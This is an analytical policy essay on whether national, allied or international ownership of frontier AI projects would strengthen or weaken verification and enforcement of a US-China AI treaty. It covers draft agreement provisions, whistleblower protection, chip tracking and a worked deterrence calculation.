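Interest in a single American government AI project grew after June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted one in a widely read essay. That November, a congressional commission on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) describe how to run one, based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and former intelligence officers. They recommend secure data centers, strict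 staff vetting, and a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons. They aim to stop China from stealing American AI and to gain a lasting advantage over China. The project would also help disrupt rival projects abroad, which would be hard to combine with a treaty that required those rivals' trust.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) bases this partnership on the F-35 fighter program, in which allies shared the costs but the United States kept control. The partnership would start with one pilot training run. If that went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, so private labs would have to join it or build smaller models. Belfield uses judgment rather than measurement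 to rank a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five, second on security and last on feasibility. The national project is the most secure but ranks last for peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse.

Belfield's plan includes arms control only in its fifth and last phase, when the partnership could host inspections to reassure China. China could not join the partnership, because Belfield thinks the risk of theft would be too high. For a treaty between the United States and China, an allied project would therefore be similar to a national one, except that more governments would observe it. A truly international project would have to include the main rivals, as the 1946 agency would have. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed such a project, a consortium that would be the only body in the world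 allowed to develop advanced AI, while its members enforced a ban on everyone else.

Other analysts expect soft nationalization through powers such as approval of large training runs, officials stationed inside labs, and seats on boards. They present this mainly as a forecast. They think buying the companies would be too expensive and provoke too much opposition, and that the government could get most of what it wants without owning them.

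In 2026 public ownership became an issue in national politics. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan for the public to own 50 percent of large AI companies through a wealth fund. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then privately asked him for a meeting. According to Fortune (2026), President Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea "a beautiful thing". Trump was under pressure from supporters such as Steve Bannon, whose show had carried attacks on AI companies over copyright, lost jobs and concentrated power.

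Some on the left want more than Sanders does. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going beyond his 50 percent. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take the companies without paying and suggests using the Defense Production Act. Using the Act this way would need a new law, because its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would turn the two companies into national laboratories if investors gave up on them. Investors have not done so. Anthropic's share sale in November was the largest on record.

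Opponents also come from both the right and the left. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the senator's proposal a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). The R Street Institute, a free-market group, points out in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people have called for central control of every major technology. On the left, Meyerson (2026) objects to state ownership run from Trump's White House and recalls the socialist Michael Harrington's remark that any idiot can nationalize a company but the question is whether he can socialize it.

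| Proposal | Who would control the AI | Who supports it | Is treaty compliance an aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single US project | The US government | Harris and Harris, a congressional commission | No, the aims are security and a lead over China |
| Allied partnership | The United States, with allies and companies | Belfield, tentatively | Only in its last phase |
| Soft nationalization | Private owners under growing state control | Mostly analysts who predict it | No, at most a side effect |
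| International consortium | Member states together | Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis | Yes, it depends on a ban on all other projects |
| Public stakes or full nationalization | The US government or a public fund | Bernie Sanders and Trump (stakes), Jacobin, Ackerman, Schneier and Sanders | No, the aims are shared wealth and public control |

### Fewer developers to watch

Inspectors can watch one developer more closely than ten. Belfield expects that international oversight of frontier AI could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, and merging their frontier work would leave a single project. It would also leave fewer developers who could break the rules. If five labs each independently have a 5 percent chance of violating a treaty in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. A state project with a lower chance of violation than that would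 look like an improvement.

But this calculation treats all violations alike, and violations by a government are harder to stop than those by a company, which a government can shut down. A state project would also be more secret, since private labs advertise their models and have to explain their spending to investors. Belfield notes that part of the Manhattan Project's money went through an account hidden from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress, and thinks a national AI project could conceal the start of a training run better than a joint one.

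Supporters of a state project could reply that a government can keep a project's work secret without hiding its size. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a declared data center. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would respond late, and the auditors would learn only whether the chip was in use. Governments might accept this even at a classified site, much as they let foreign inspectors count covered warheads. But the method would not reveal undeclared chips, so it would work much better for monitoring a known project than for finding a covert one.

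The warning signal proposed in 1946 requires an international owner. If the US government had a monopoly on frontier AI, an unlicensed private data center in Texas would alarm US officials, but Chinese inspectors would still have to work out what the US government was doing in its own, lawful data centers. If a shared agency owned every large cluster of AI chips in both countries, both governments could treat any other large cluster as a violation.

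AI chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment in one way. Each type of nuclear equipment under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies. But Belfield's partnership could sell its used chips to licensed companies whenever it bought a newer generation. A violator could collect enough of these chips for a prohibited training run, so an agency that wanted a clear signal would have to keep its old chips or destroy them.

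### One chain of command

If a treaty required a pause, a president in charge of the only AI project could order one the same day. With several private labs, the government might first have to argue with each company's lawyers about what the rules covered. Other parties to the treaty would also find it easier to hold a government responsible for violations by its own project, though Pakistan avoided responsibility for A. Q. Khan's sales of nuclear technology by blaming him personally.

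The same president could also break the treaty quickly. A president who needed a private lab would have to persuade or compel it, and the company could refuse, sue or complain in public, as Anthropic did in 2026. The staff of a state project could still resign or refuse orders, but there would be no independent board between them and the president.

Private ownership offers only limited protection, since a government would need just one willing lab. Lawmakers could also require several people to consent to a large training run. Harris and Harris want such safeguards so that no single person or group can use the technology unchecked. Their model is the nuclear chain of command, which is an odd choice because an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the AI research group Forethought, asks what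 would make a central project respect such checks once it became very powerful. Nobody has a convincing answer yet. A legal consent requirement would still help in the early years, while courts and legislators could enforce it.

Allies would make a secret violation somewhat harder to organize. Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions in the partnership, but other governments would have to know about major training runs and could withdraw their money and chips.

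An international agency would guard better against cheating, because no government could order its staff to cheat. But a government could seize the agency's property on its territory, a danger that worried Baruch in 1946. A country that seized an AI data center might copy the trained model within hours, leaving the other parties almost no time to react. Baruch wanted to spread the dangerous plants around the world. An AI agency could similarly split its models and training runs among several countries, so that no one country held a complete system. Belfield cites an experiment in which training a small model this way took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. That delay is a serious disadvantage for a company in a race, but it would be acceptable to an agency whose members had agreed to slow AI down.

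### No commercial pressure to race

Companies compete for customers and investors, and some would run out of money if they stopped. Belfield argues that this pushes them to release systems quickly and lets them ignore risks to other people. Schneier and Sanders complain about rival training runs meant to keep investors excited, and think public laboratories could limit training according to its cost and public benefit. A state laboratory doesn't depend on sales, so it could obey a pause without going bankrupt. It would also have no shareholders demanding that the government weaken the treaty.

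But a government that takes over AI to protect itself from a rival has a military reason to hurry. It may believe that it would lose a war by falling behind, where a company would lose money. Harris and Harris want safety to influence which capabilities the project develops, but they would balance it against the need for speed. Forethought expects that an American project would probably lead China to centralize and accelerate its own work. Leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China could also find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment.

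Forethought also gives the best argument for centralization. Combining the chips of several American labs could speed up the project and widen its lead, and a country far ahead has time to stop and test its systems. However, bureaucracy might slow the project, and China might speed up as much as the United States did. Forethought guesses that centralizing Western development would probably do more harm than good overall, mainly because it would concentrate power, but the group is very uncertain.

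A treaty strengthens the case for state control somewhat. Both governments would already have agreed to limit the race between them, and state control would remove commercial pressure as a reason to break that agreement. But the governments could also reduce that pressure by regulating private labs, for example by applying the same limit to all of them so that none lost customers by obeying it. State ownership is probably not the safest way to reduce the pressure.

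The consultants of 1946 cared most about rivalry between nations, which national ownership leaves in place. If the United States and China jointly owned a project, neither could openly use its results to get ahead of the other. Joint ownership would therefore remove much of the motive to race, unlike a national project or Belfield's partnership.

### Better protection against theft

A treaty can fail even if every party obeys it, because someone outside it might steal an advanced model and develop it further. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, and that the third level protects only against criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Resisting a determined state would require the fourth or fifth level. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American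 lab. They rely heavily on interviews with insiders, so outsiders cannot easily check this. But a government project could very likely protect its secrets better than these companies did.

The same protection would leave fewer outside witnesses. At the highest security levels, Belfield expects staff to work in windowless rooms without their phones, answer questions about their finances and private lives, and need permission to travel to a conference. The government might hire only citizens without close relatives in rival countries. Engineers would have fewer chances to talk to outsiders, and fewer outsiders would know enough to recognize a violation. Forethought similarly argues that competing labs have the expertise and motive to expose one another's misconduct, and that this check would disappear if the government merged them.

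Theft also gives a rival information about what a country is doing. If Harris and Harris are right, China may sometimes know more about an American lab's progress than the US government does. Theft is a poor way to verify a treaty, but stopping it would leave China with less information unless the United States provided another source.

Better-designed security could reduce this conflict. A project has to protect its models and methods, but it could still publish how many chips and how much electricity it uses, and give other parties edited versions of its safety tests. Belfield also suggests strong internal protection for whistleblowers and oversight by Congress and the courts. These measures would help against misconduct that the president didn't know about, but much less against a violation that the president ordered and Congress supported.

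The government could improve security at the labs without owning them, by setting the standard and providing expert help. Forethought thinks companies might pay for very strong security if the government required it, because so much money depends on staying in the market.

Theft by a member would matter less in an international agency that included the main rivals, since every member would already have some access. Its foreign employees would also be able to report what they saw to their own governments. But a larger and more varied staff would give outside countries and criminal groups more chances to steal from it. Belfield considers this risk unacceptable in a project that includes China, while the planners of 1946 accepted that an international agency would end the American monopoly sooner. Which risk is worse depends on whether the parties fear each other more than they fear outsiders.

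### A government that can deliver what it signs

A government that signs a treaty covering private labs still has to pass laws, hire inspectors and resist lobbying by the companies. This can take decades, as it has under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that owned its only frontier lab could start complying by giving an order. State ownership would be most useful to a government with a weak legal system but firm control of its agencies.

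A government that ran its own AI project would be regulating itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and also judged whether the plants were safe. Critics said the commission neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress split it into separate agencies. Similarly, the officials who report to other treaty parties on AI compliance might work for the department that built the system.

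Partial ownership creates a milder conflict. LPE Project, a left-wing legal forum, supports the Sanders plan partly because the public fund would have board seats and could block decisions that harm Americans. But if a treaty stopped the companies from growing, the fund would lose money, and so would the citizens who received its payments. Those citizens might vote against the treaty that the fund's board members were supposed to respect.

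The Acheson-Lilienthal Report saw an advantage in having one body both develop and regulate the technology, on the grounds that a body that only polices others soon stops understanding their work. This is a good argument for an international agency, whose member governments would be watching one another from inside. It is weaker for a national project, where everyone answers to the same leader. A government could get much of the same expertise by giving a separate regulator its own researchers and enough chips to test models, and by admitting foreign inspectors.

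A government with complete control over its companies may still choose not to comply with a treaty, as Russia did with the 9M729 missile. State ownership helps most when a government wants to comply but can't make its companies obey, and such governments are not the ones other parties fear most.

An international agency would still depend on governments to hand over their models and chips, and the 1946 argument about who goes first could easily return. The leading country would want working controls before it gave anything up, while the others would want it to surrender its lead before they let inspectors in. The governments would also have to decide who could overrule the agency. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AI with general human-level ability could become, in effect, a world government. If a shared agency gained that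 much power, it might be a greater danger to its members than they were to one another.

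## How draft AI agreements deal with a state that cheats

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute leaves chips with their present owners, whereas an international agency that owned every large AI project would need governments to surrender their chips and models. The draft relies on inspectors, satellites and informants to catch cheating. Scher and colleagues warn that a secret state project inside a member country could cause the agreement to fail. Yet much of the draft depends on help from the government under suspicion, and the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself.

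### Limits on training and research

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that existed before the agreement. Other runs above 10²² FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center. The 10²⁴ limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much.

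Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the top limit.

These rules bind governments as well as companies. Each party promises not to exceed the limits itself and not to let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. It also promises not to conduct or allow prohibited research, which can include work on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. An unauthorized training run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser doesn't have to prove the government's intent.

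The draft requires each party to set up an agency that punishes domestic researchers and organizations severely enough to deter them, but it assigns nobody to prosecute the officials who run that party's government. Scher and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring, so the draft also allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, which are the most natural places for a state to put a covert project.

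### What the suspected government could refuse

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if all its members agreed.

| Provision of the draft | How it works | Does it need the suspected government's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips and training runs | Each party declares them | Yes |
| Monitoring of declared data centers | Inspectors, cameras and sensors check what the chips are doing | Yes |
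| Punishment of prohibited research | A national agency penalizes researchers and firms | Yes |
| Interviews | American and Chinese officials question researchers | Yes |
| Ban on retaliation | The home government leaves whistleblowers alone | Yes |
| Asylum | Another party takes in a whistleblower and family | No, once they have left the country |
| Satellites and spying | Each party uses its own intelligence services | No |
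| Challenge inspection | Inspectors enter a suspected site within 24 hours | Yes |
| Official finding of a violation | The Council demands chips or calls for sanctions | Only if the suspect is on the Council |
| Sanctions or force by another party | That party acts on its own evidence | No |

A challenge inspection could go ahead only if the Council approved it unanimously, the inspected country accepted the individual inspectors, and its officials let them into the site. Inspections are much harder to stop under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled this provision, because they go ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against them within 12 hours. Even so, no party to the convention has ever requested a challenge inspection.

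The draft would work better against countries other than the United States and China. If American and Chinese intelligence agencies both suspected a site in a third country, they could order an inspection without that country's vote. Foreign officials could watch the site during the 24 hours before entry and search vehicles leaving it.

A refusal would also give the other parties information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes the option of treating refusal as a violation in itself, so that a government couldn't escape blame by keeping inspectors out, but blame wouldn't give the inspectors access. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection of sites linked to undeclared plutonium and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments became more suspicious, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

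### Why the 1–10 percent estimate does not cover state projects

Scher lists covert state programs, established companies, and independent researchers with few resources as possible violators. If an agreement made frontier research a crime, Scher expects total effort on it to fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because people would fear prison and disgrace and investors would stop funding the work. Scher calls this estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on whether enforcement is credible.

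A ban would plausibly deter companies and academics. A researcher who can earn a good living from permitted work has little reason to risk prison, and a company can't easily raise billions for an illegal product. But a state could fund its own project and protect the staff from prosecution. The staff might see the work as patriotic, and the only other people who knew about it would be colleagues who probably agreed.

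Criminalization could even help a state recruit. The agreement would put many specialists out of work, and only a covert state project could offer them their old work without the risk of prison at home. Scher and colleagues recognize the general danger and point to a center set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. An AI agreement would need something similar, with salaries high enough to compete with those at a secret laboratory.

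The remaining 1 to 10 percent could also be enough for a serious project. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. If staff fell in proportion to effort, 50 to 500 people would remain. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and a single government project of that size could employ most or all of the remaining researchers. In that case, a dangerous violation could occur even if worldwide effort had fallen by 90 percent.

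The ban would still slow an AI project run by a state that cheats. Its researchers could no longer learn from new public papers on prohibited topics or rely on commercial customers to pay for chips. Some specialists would refuse to join, whatever protection the state offered. The number who would refuse is unknown. Scher's estimate doesn't apply, because it concerns people who expect the government to enforce the law against them.

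### Getting a report past the state

Scher's catalog contains 28 ways to verify research limits or make violations less likely. Eight target covert projects. Another 17 monitor declared organizations and chips. These can't find a hidden laboratory, but they can stop it from using declared chips. For example, inspectors could review the code for each large training run and look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. A covert project that had invented such a method could then use it only on hidden chips.

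The draft agreement would protect employees, officials and suppliers who report violations, along with their relatives, and would cancel any contract that forbade such reports. Many people besides researchers, including electricians, security guards and accountants, could notice an undeclared data center.

Encryption offers little protection to a whistleblower who has a camera behind the desk or a computer that the state has tampered with. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests regular visits to an office that foreign inspectors secure. The government would have to send all the relevant staff, and every visit would last the same amount of time, so guards couldn't identify a whistleblower by the length of the conversation. Inspectors could also show staff what the government has declared about their work and ask whether it is accurate.

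A hostile government could leave the covert staff off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could check the people it sends against published papers and ask them technical questions, and an impostor might reveal the deception. But inspectors would have trouble noticing that recent graduates with no public record were missing. The government could also divide the work so that few people understood its purpose, as the Soviet Union did at Biopreparat.

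Interviews could expose cheating even when the people interviewed don't intend to reveal anything, because it is hard for a large group to keep a lie consistent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends holding them on neutral ground, with guarantees of asylum and safety. The later draft agreement weakens this idea by letting the researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. A researcher would be unwise to describe a secret project in front of an official from their own government. A neutral lawyer could guard against misconduct without creating that risk.

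The home government could still undermine interviews on neutral ground by refusing permission to travel, coaching the researcher beforehand, or keeping the researcher's family at home. It would have more trouble hiding the disappearance of well-known people. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The draft would similarly let inspectors keep track of where former AI researchers work. This would be most useful in the early years, before a state could train replacements unknown abroad.

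Whistleblowers and interviews will become less useful if AI systems take over the research, because a state would then need few scientists. It would still need people to build and maintain the data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility of training AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove this training, but the people who removed it could become witnesses too.

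### Asylum and money

The draft requires parties to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, provide travel documents, and arrange safe transit. American law has precedents for this. A 1949 act let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 act offered 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

Including families removes one of a government's strongest means of pressure, but only if the families can leave. The draft forbids governments from restricting whistleblowers' movements in retaliation, but doesn't clearly stop them from restricting everyone on a project before anyone has spoken. A state could require all its AI staff to get permission for foreign travel and describe this as ordinary protection of secrets. The agreement could close this gap by guaranteeing former AI researchers and their families a right to travel together.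 A refusal would give other parties an early warning.

Ordinary refugee law would give whistleblowers weak protection. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution. An engineer still at home doesn't qualify, and a government could call the case a normal prosecution for leaking secrets. Scher and colleagues think a supplementary agreement may be necessary to establish that reporting an AI violation is grounds for protection.

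The draft leaves out rewards for whistleblowers because governments might see them as payment for disloyalty. Scher's later paper includes them. Money could help whistleblowers who would have to abandon a career and a home. Since a guilty state won't fine itself to fund the rewards, the parties would need to put the money into a fund in advance. They should keep it outside the ordinary treaty budget, which the Council controls, so that a suspected state on the Council couldn't block a payment.

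Rewards also encourage false reports, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests paying only after independent confirmation. A hostile state could then block payment by refusing the inspection needed to confirm a report. It could also send false informants to waste investigators' time, or prosecute a real one as a paid foreign agent. To make refusing inspections less effective, the fund could accept satellite images or purchase records as confirmation and pay to relocate an informant's family before the investigation ends.

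### International warrants and orders from the top

Researchers write down their ideas and results, so a search of files and computers could reveal prohibited work even after somebody had moved the chips. The international judge in Scher's proposal, whom the host country would have to accept, would guard against both lenient local police and foreign investigators looking for unrelated secrets.

A government could block this by never agreeing on a judge, so the parties would need to appoint one before a dispute arose. Even then, the government could refuse entry or use a delay to destroy evidence. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a shipping container about 12 meters long, and a truck could remove it well within the 24 hours the draft allows. Foreign officials could search the truck only if they reached the site before it left.

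Scher wants world leaders to declare publicly that joining a covert project is an offense, even under orders. Besides warning subordinates, the declaration could help a leader who intends to comply control an agency with plans of its own. In 1975 the CIA disclosed that it still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, although President Nixon had ordered the destruction of such stocks five years earlier.

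An insincere leader could make the declaration and secretly approve the project. Subordinates would then have to decide which statement to believe, and they would be paid to follow the secret one and threatened if they refused. The declaration would be more useful if national law let later governments prosecute anyone who relied on the secret order. It might at least make officials ask for the order in writing, which would create evidence for a future whistleblower.

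### Finding the chips without insiders

Even if every insider stays silent, other countries can look for the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

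Records of who owns AI chips don't necessarily show where the chips are. Epoch has identified facilities that hold only about 15 percent of the chips, though it searched just for large facilities. A known owner could also be lending chips to its government. Ownership records would therefore be more useful against smugglers than against a state with a cooperative cloud company.

Satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, mostly because of the cooling equipment. A 2,000-square-meter building with a row of cooling towers stands out. At one megawatt, or 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a hotel. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

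A facility too small for satellites to recognize could still break the draft's rules quickly. These times follow from the estimates of chip speed by Scher and colleagues:

| Size of cluster | Approximate power | Time to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for a run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | 12 days | 3 years |
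| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | 4 months | 32 years |

The last column matters because leading companies already train models with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A hidden one-megawatt site would violate the agreement within two weeks but would need years to train a model on that scale. Better methods could shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, the four-month run would take about two weeks. The research ban is meant to slow this trend, but a covert project could keep working on better methods.

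A government that wants to hide a data center can refuse to share electricity records, close its airspace to foreign aircraft, and put the chips inside an aluminum smelter, where high power use is normal. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest inspecting all smelters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

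Tracking every new chip from the factory onward would gradually make cheating easier to detect, because only a few companies make the essential parts. It would work less well for chips that a government had hidden before the agreement began, so intelligence agencies would need to start counting those chips before the treaty was signed.

### Penalties from outside

Under the draft, a party with a complaint first notifies the suspected party, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The complainant can then ask the Council for an inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". This term covers computer sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. A party with credible evidence can also take Protective Actions without the Council's permission.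 Except in emergencies, it should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

This schedule is fast for diplomacy but slow compared with the training times above. A site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the limit before its government had acknowledged the complaint. The schedule is better suited to stopping a much larger run.

The most useful economic penalty would probably be a ban on selling chips and chipmaking machines to the violator. It would take time to work, because the violator could keep using the chips it already had. It would also need allies to join. A ban against the United States, for example, would fail if Taiwan and the Netherlands refused, because the United States designs most AI chips but depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines to make them. China has begun to make its own AI chips, so a ban will affect it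 less over time.

Visa bans and asset freezes could penalize the officials responsible, but many heads of secret programs don't need to travel or keep money abroad. Scher and colleagues suggest exploring whether crimes against humanity could cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. They don't mention the officials who might order the work, although the case for punishing those officials is at least as strong.

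The International Criminal Court, which tries such crimes, does not accept official position as a defense. But neither the United States nor China has joined it, and it depends on its members to make arrests. In March 2023 it issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. He stayed away from a summit in South Africa that August, but in September 2024 he visited Mongolia, which is a member of the court but didn't arrest him. A warrant can restrict an official's travel for years without leading to a trial.

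### The danger of force against a nuclear power

The attacks that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents for Protective Actions all hit countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998, the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed many Iranian centrifuges, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States and China are the countries most capable of a covert frontier AI project, and both could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

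In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union never attacked, even though China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had few weapons. Attacks on nuclear powers don't always lead to nuclear war. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air bases, and the next month Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers. But neither attack threatened to take away a technology that the victim expected to decide its future.

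Scher and colleagues try to reduce the danger by having every party promise not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocations or retaliate against them. A government that had already broken the agreement's central rule would have little reason to keep this promise. If its leaders believed their project was close to success, their reason to defend it would be strongest at the same time as their rival's reason to attack it. Cyber sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it may only delay the project.

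An attacker could also be wrong about whether a state had cheated. The Council would review an attack only afterward, and the evidence for a hidden data center might be little more than an unusual electricity bill and one informant's word. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programs that turned out not to exist. A similar mistake between nuclear powers could be far worse, so the parties need penalties they can impose early and later reverse.

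### Penalties that need no vote

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offers a way around the veto. If one participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto the continued suspension but not the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China called the move invalid, so its effect depended partly on which countries enforced the sanctions.

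An AI agreement could likewise stop sales of new chips to a party that refuses an inspection, and resume them only when the other parties are satisfied. Scher and colleagues also describe a technical version, in which new chips contain locks and stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licenses. Another option they describe is a switch that lets the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's declared data centers.

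A switch that disables AI chips would be dangerous because one government could use it to damage the other's economy, and a hacker might find a way to use it too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips. If the suspect is one of them, it could veto enforcement, so the others would have to exclude it from that vote. Expiring licenses are safer than a switch that disables chips permanently, because the chips can work again once the dispute is over. Neither method would stop a covert project that used only older chips without locks.

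## A worked calculation of the deterrence that is lost

State direction weakens both detection and punishment. The calculation below uses only invented numbers to show how these losses combine. It does not estimate their real size, because nobody has measured how often insiders report secret AI projects or what sanctions would cost a government that ran one.

### A company and a state project

Suppose a prohibited training run is worth 100 units to whoever carries it out. If a private company does so, insiders expose it with a probability of 0.4, inspectors with a probability of 0.5 and foreign intelligence services with a probability of 0.3. These can't simply be added, because the sum, 1.2, counts some discoveries more than once. The way around this is to work out the chance that everybody misses the run. If the three channels are independent, so that a failure in one makes failure in the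 others no more likely, then

detection = 1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.3) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.79

A company that gets caught loses 300 units, half to domestic penalties and half to foreign ones. The expected loss from a violation is 0.79 × 300 = 237, more than twice the gain, so the company obeys the treaty.

Suppose the government runs the project. The probability that insiders expose it falls to 0.1, because talking has become a crime. Fear of retaliation discouraged even the known whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied in more than 40 percent of cases, though those people spoke anyway. The probability that inspectors succeed is only 0.2, since the government can delay them or keep them out. Foreign intelligence stays at 0.3 because satellites and spies don't need the government's permission, though this may be generous given how good some states are at security. The probability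 of detection is now 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.496.

Domestic penalties vanish, which leaves the 150 units from abroad. The expected penalty is 0.496 × 150 = 74.4, less than the gain of 100, so the violation is worthwhile. Foreign penalties would have to exceed 100 / 0.496, or about 202, to deter it. Other governments would therefore have to add about 52 units. That is only about a third of what the state removed at home, because the penalties on the company were much higher than necessary.

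Deterrence also depends on the kind of penalty. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, sorted the consequences for a state caught cheating into hostile world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and military measures that go further. Restoration alone could not deter the state in this example. If it cancels exactly the 100 units gained, the state loses nothing by being caught and keeps the full gain if it isn't, so it can expect to gain from cheating unless detection is certain. To deter it, some of the foreign penalties have to leave it worse off than if it had complied.

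### Why the loss has no single division

The expected cost fell by 237 − 74.4 = 162.6 units. The split of this drop between weaker penalties and weaker detection depends on which change the calculation applies first.

| Order of removal | Loss from weaker penalties | Loss from weaker detection |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties first | 118.5 (73%) | 44.1 (27%) |
| Detection first | 74.4 (46%) | 88.2 (54%) |
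| Average of the two orders | 96.45 (59%) | 66.15 (41%) |

Losing 150 units of penalty lowers the expected penalty by 118.5 units when the probability of detection is 0.79, but by only 74.4 units when it is 0.496. The difference of 44.1 units arises only because both the penalty and the probability of detection changed, and the example gives no basis for attributing it to one or the other.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin objected to this kind of division in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974), using the example of two workers building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each worker's bricks shows how much each contributed. But if one only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick is meaningless. Detection and punishment are like mortar and bricks, because a violator loses nothing unless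 the violation is both detected and punished.

Economists often face the same problem. As a compromise, *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging each cause's contribution over every possible order, which makes the shares add up and favors no order over another. Here, this method assigns 59 percent of the loss to penalties. It is a reasonable accounting convention, but it doesn't answer Lewontin's objection, and the result still depends on how the causes are grouped. Treating insiders and inspectors as separate causes raises the share for penalties to just over 60 percent.

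A more basic difficulty is that a potential violator either complies or doesn't. If the state had removed only the domestic penalties, the expected cost would have been 0.79 × 150 = 118.5, still more than the gain from violating. If it had weakened only detection, the expected cost would have been 0.496 × 300 = 148.8, also more than the gain. Deterrence fails only when the state does both, and no percentage expresses that.

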